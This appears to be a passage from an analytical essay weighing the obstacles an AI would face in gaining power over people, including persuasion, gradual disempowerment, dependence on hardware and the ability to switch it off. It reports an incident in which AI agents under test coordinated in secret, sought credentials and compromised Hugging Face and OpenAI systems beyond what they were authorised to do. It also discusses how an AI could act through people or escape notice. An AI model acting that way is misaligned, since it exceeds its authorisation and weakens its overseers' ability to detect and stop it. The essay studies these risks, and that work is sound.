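If an AI persuades a woman to support a new tax, she is acting on her own opinion and will oppose the tax if she changes her mind. Someone who accepts an authority keeps following its directions even after deciding that those directions are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test for this. The people in their study also did not know whether they were talking to an AI, so we can't infer from the results whether they would have accepted one as a superior.

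Persuasion could still bring an AI control indirectly, through people who already have authority. An official only has to stay persuaded until they sign a contract, so it hardly matters that the effect fades. Ruling a country by persuasion would be much harder, since the AI would have to keep renewing the agreement of millions of people on one issue after another. Running many copies of itself would help. A typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and 10,000 copies could hold as many in a quarter of an hour, if they could find 10,000 people willing to talk.

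Other people would have persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when every side can use the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. The power gained through an AI's persuasiveness could then go to its owner rather than to the AI.

### Handing over control without deciding to

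An AI that people already rely on may not need to persuade anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it. Once it does, it has less reason to care what people want. An institution that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't. These changes can reinforce each other. For example, firms that run on AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

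Suppose a town council uses an AI to draft its decisions on building permits. In the first year, ten planning officers check the drafts and reverse 5 per cent of them. The drafts improve, the officers reverse fewer, and the council reduces the staff to two. Five years later, the officers reverse almost nothing, partly because the drafts are good and partly because nobody there still knows the rules well enough to spot a bad one. The council still has its formal authority, and it never voted to give up any real authority.

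The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was a small example of people coming to depend on AI. The researchers could not have read the transcripts in their six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents. They tried to check it by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR says it had to defer to them substantially. Unlike the council, the researchers knew they were depending on AI and warned their readers about it.

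Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, so in them society slides towards disaster without a serious fight. But people act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs or influence may organise long before it does. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict could slow, divert or reverse the spread of AI, and that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

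This is a fair criticism of any forecast that just extends a trend, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. People therefore have the most leverage early on, when they have lost little and may see no reason to use it.

Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them about losing control and advise them on how to keep it. That would help a great deal if most systems worked for individuals. But companies and government departments deploy many of them, and a system that faithfully serves an insurance company may not warn the company's customers. If AI does what its owners want, the more likely danger is that a few people gain power over everyone else.

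People also have less control now than they might think. In a democracy, most citizens might want a particular data centre to close and still be unable to close it, because the law protects its owner. AI could add many more decisions to those the public already can't control.

### What an AI still needs from people

An AI runs on chips that people make in some of the world's most complicated factories, and it needs electricity, cooling and repairs. This makes it much more dependent than a person, since a human rebel in the hills needs little more than food and a few friends. An AI could design a better power station, but people would have to build most of it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point about the economy, that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

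An AI also has no legal standing. It can't hold a bank account, sign a contract or sue in its own name, and the Albanian court's ruling on Diella treats even a "virtual minister" as a tool. People could let an AI use their legal standing, much as a fraudster can work through a company someone else registered. An AI with money could likewise pay people to do physical work. The need for legal standing and physical work is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI acting against everyone, but a smaller one for an AI that some people profit from helping.

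People can also switch an AI off. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the argument that people will have many chances to step in before AI becomes an existential threat, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The Hugging Face incident supports part of this. On 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Few human movements could lose all their leaders in one night. But METR does not know why the runs ended together, and later agents found the message board and adopted some of the first agents' habits.

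But people can use a checkpoint only if they know there is something to stop. According to METR, OpenAI had paused some tests in early July while it investigated unauthorised activity, and had erased an earlier message board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within a day. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI reports that agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

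The July pause shows that OpenAI could halt its tests when it saw a reason to, but it is weaker evidence that people could stop an AI in the future. METR reports that OpenAI began investigating after the agents' activity had caused an outage, so agents that didn't cause one might have gone unnoticed for longer. The attack on Hugging Face then started four days after testing resumed. Tests are also easier to stop than most systems, since hardly anyone outside the company depends on them. Switching off a system that runs hospitals and payments would hurt people immediately, and many of them would object.

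Competition makes stopping an AI even harder. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China encourages both to cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. For the same reason, a government could be able to shut down an AI but afraid to do it.

### Whether an AI would seek power

These obstacles matter less if an AI would never try to gain power. Many researchers expect that it would, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines this idea mathematically and concludes that it is partly right.

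Tarsney imagines knowing nothing about what an agent wants, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one path leaves nine outcomes open and another leads only to a tenth, nine in ten such agents would have their favourite among the nine and take the path with more options. If one path left every outcome open, no agent could do better on the other, whatever it wanted. This is why he thinks the argument predicts most about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

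In more ordinary choices it often predicts nothing. A large fortune and a seat in parliament each make possible some things that the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney also assumes that agents always choose whatever best serves their goals on average, which may not be true of real systems. Developers also don't pick an AI's goals at random, though he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train out unwanted tendencies.

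Two other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow (2024) accepts that some aims are useful for nearly any goal but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. Thorstad (2024) argues that the existing mathematical results do little to support fears of catastrophe. Both mainly criticise arguments that an AI would seek power, and neither claims to have proved that it wouldn't.

The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that the pattern can occur on a small scale. The agents had no goal beyond passing a test, yet two-thirds of the 100 that METR classified mentioned wanting wider access or credentials. But they had been told to hack, and they wanted control of computers, which is very different from control of people. Most goals also give an AI a reason not to seek power, as long as people would probably switch it off for trying.

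### The obstacles compared

The table compares an AI with a very clever person as of late 2026. Some entries would change if AI systems ran the factories and power stations they depend on.

| Obstacle | For an AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proving ability where people can check the answers | Weaker | Copies can build up a long record quickly |
| Proving ability on moral and political questions | Unchanged | People still disagree about which answers are right |
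| Winning trust | Stronger | Its aims are hard to check, and copies can't give an independent second opinion |
| Changing people's opinions | Weaker | It writes faster than expert persuaders, although most of the effect fades |
| Needing allies who might turn on it, if its copies share one aim | Absent | The copies add their power together |
| Needing allies who might turn on it, if its copies have separate aims | Unchanged | The copies have the same reasons to distrust each other as people do |
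| Others uniting against it | Stronger | They can cut off its computers without having to fight or kill anyone, if they notice in time |
| People's dislike of being outranked | Weaker | It has no human rank, although its owner does |
| Getting people to obey when they disagree | Unchanged | Nobody has shown that persuasive AI can do this |
| Needing people to hand over control openly | Weaker | They may come to rely on it one task at a time |
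| Needing other people's labour and equipment | Stronger | It can't run without chips, electricity and repairs |
| Holding property or office | Stronger | It has no legal standing of its own |
| Having a right to rule | Unchanged | Knowing best gives an AI no better claim than it gives a person |
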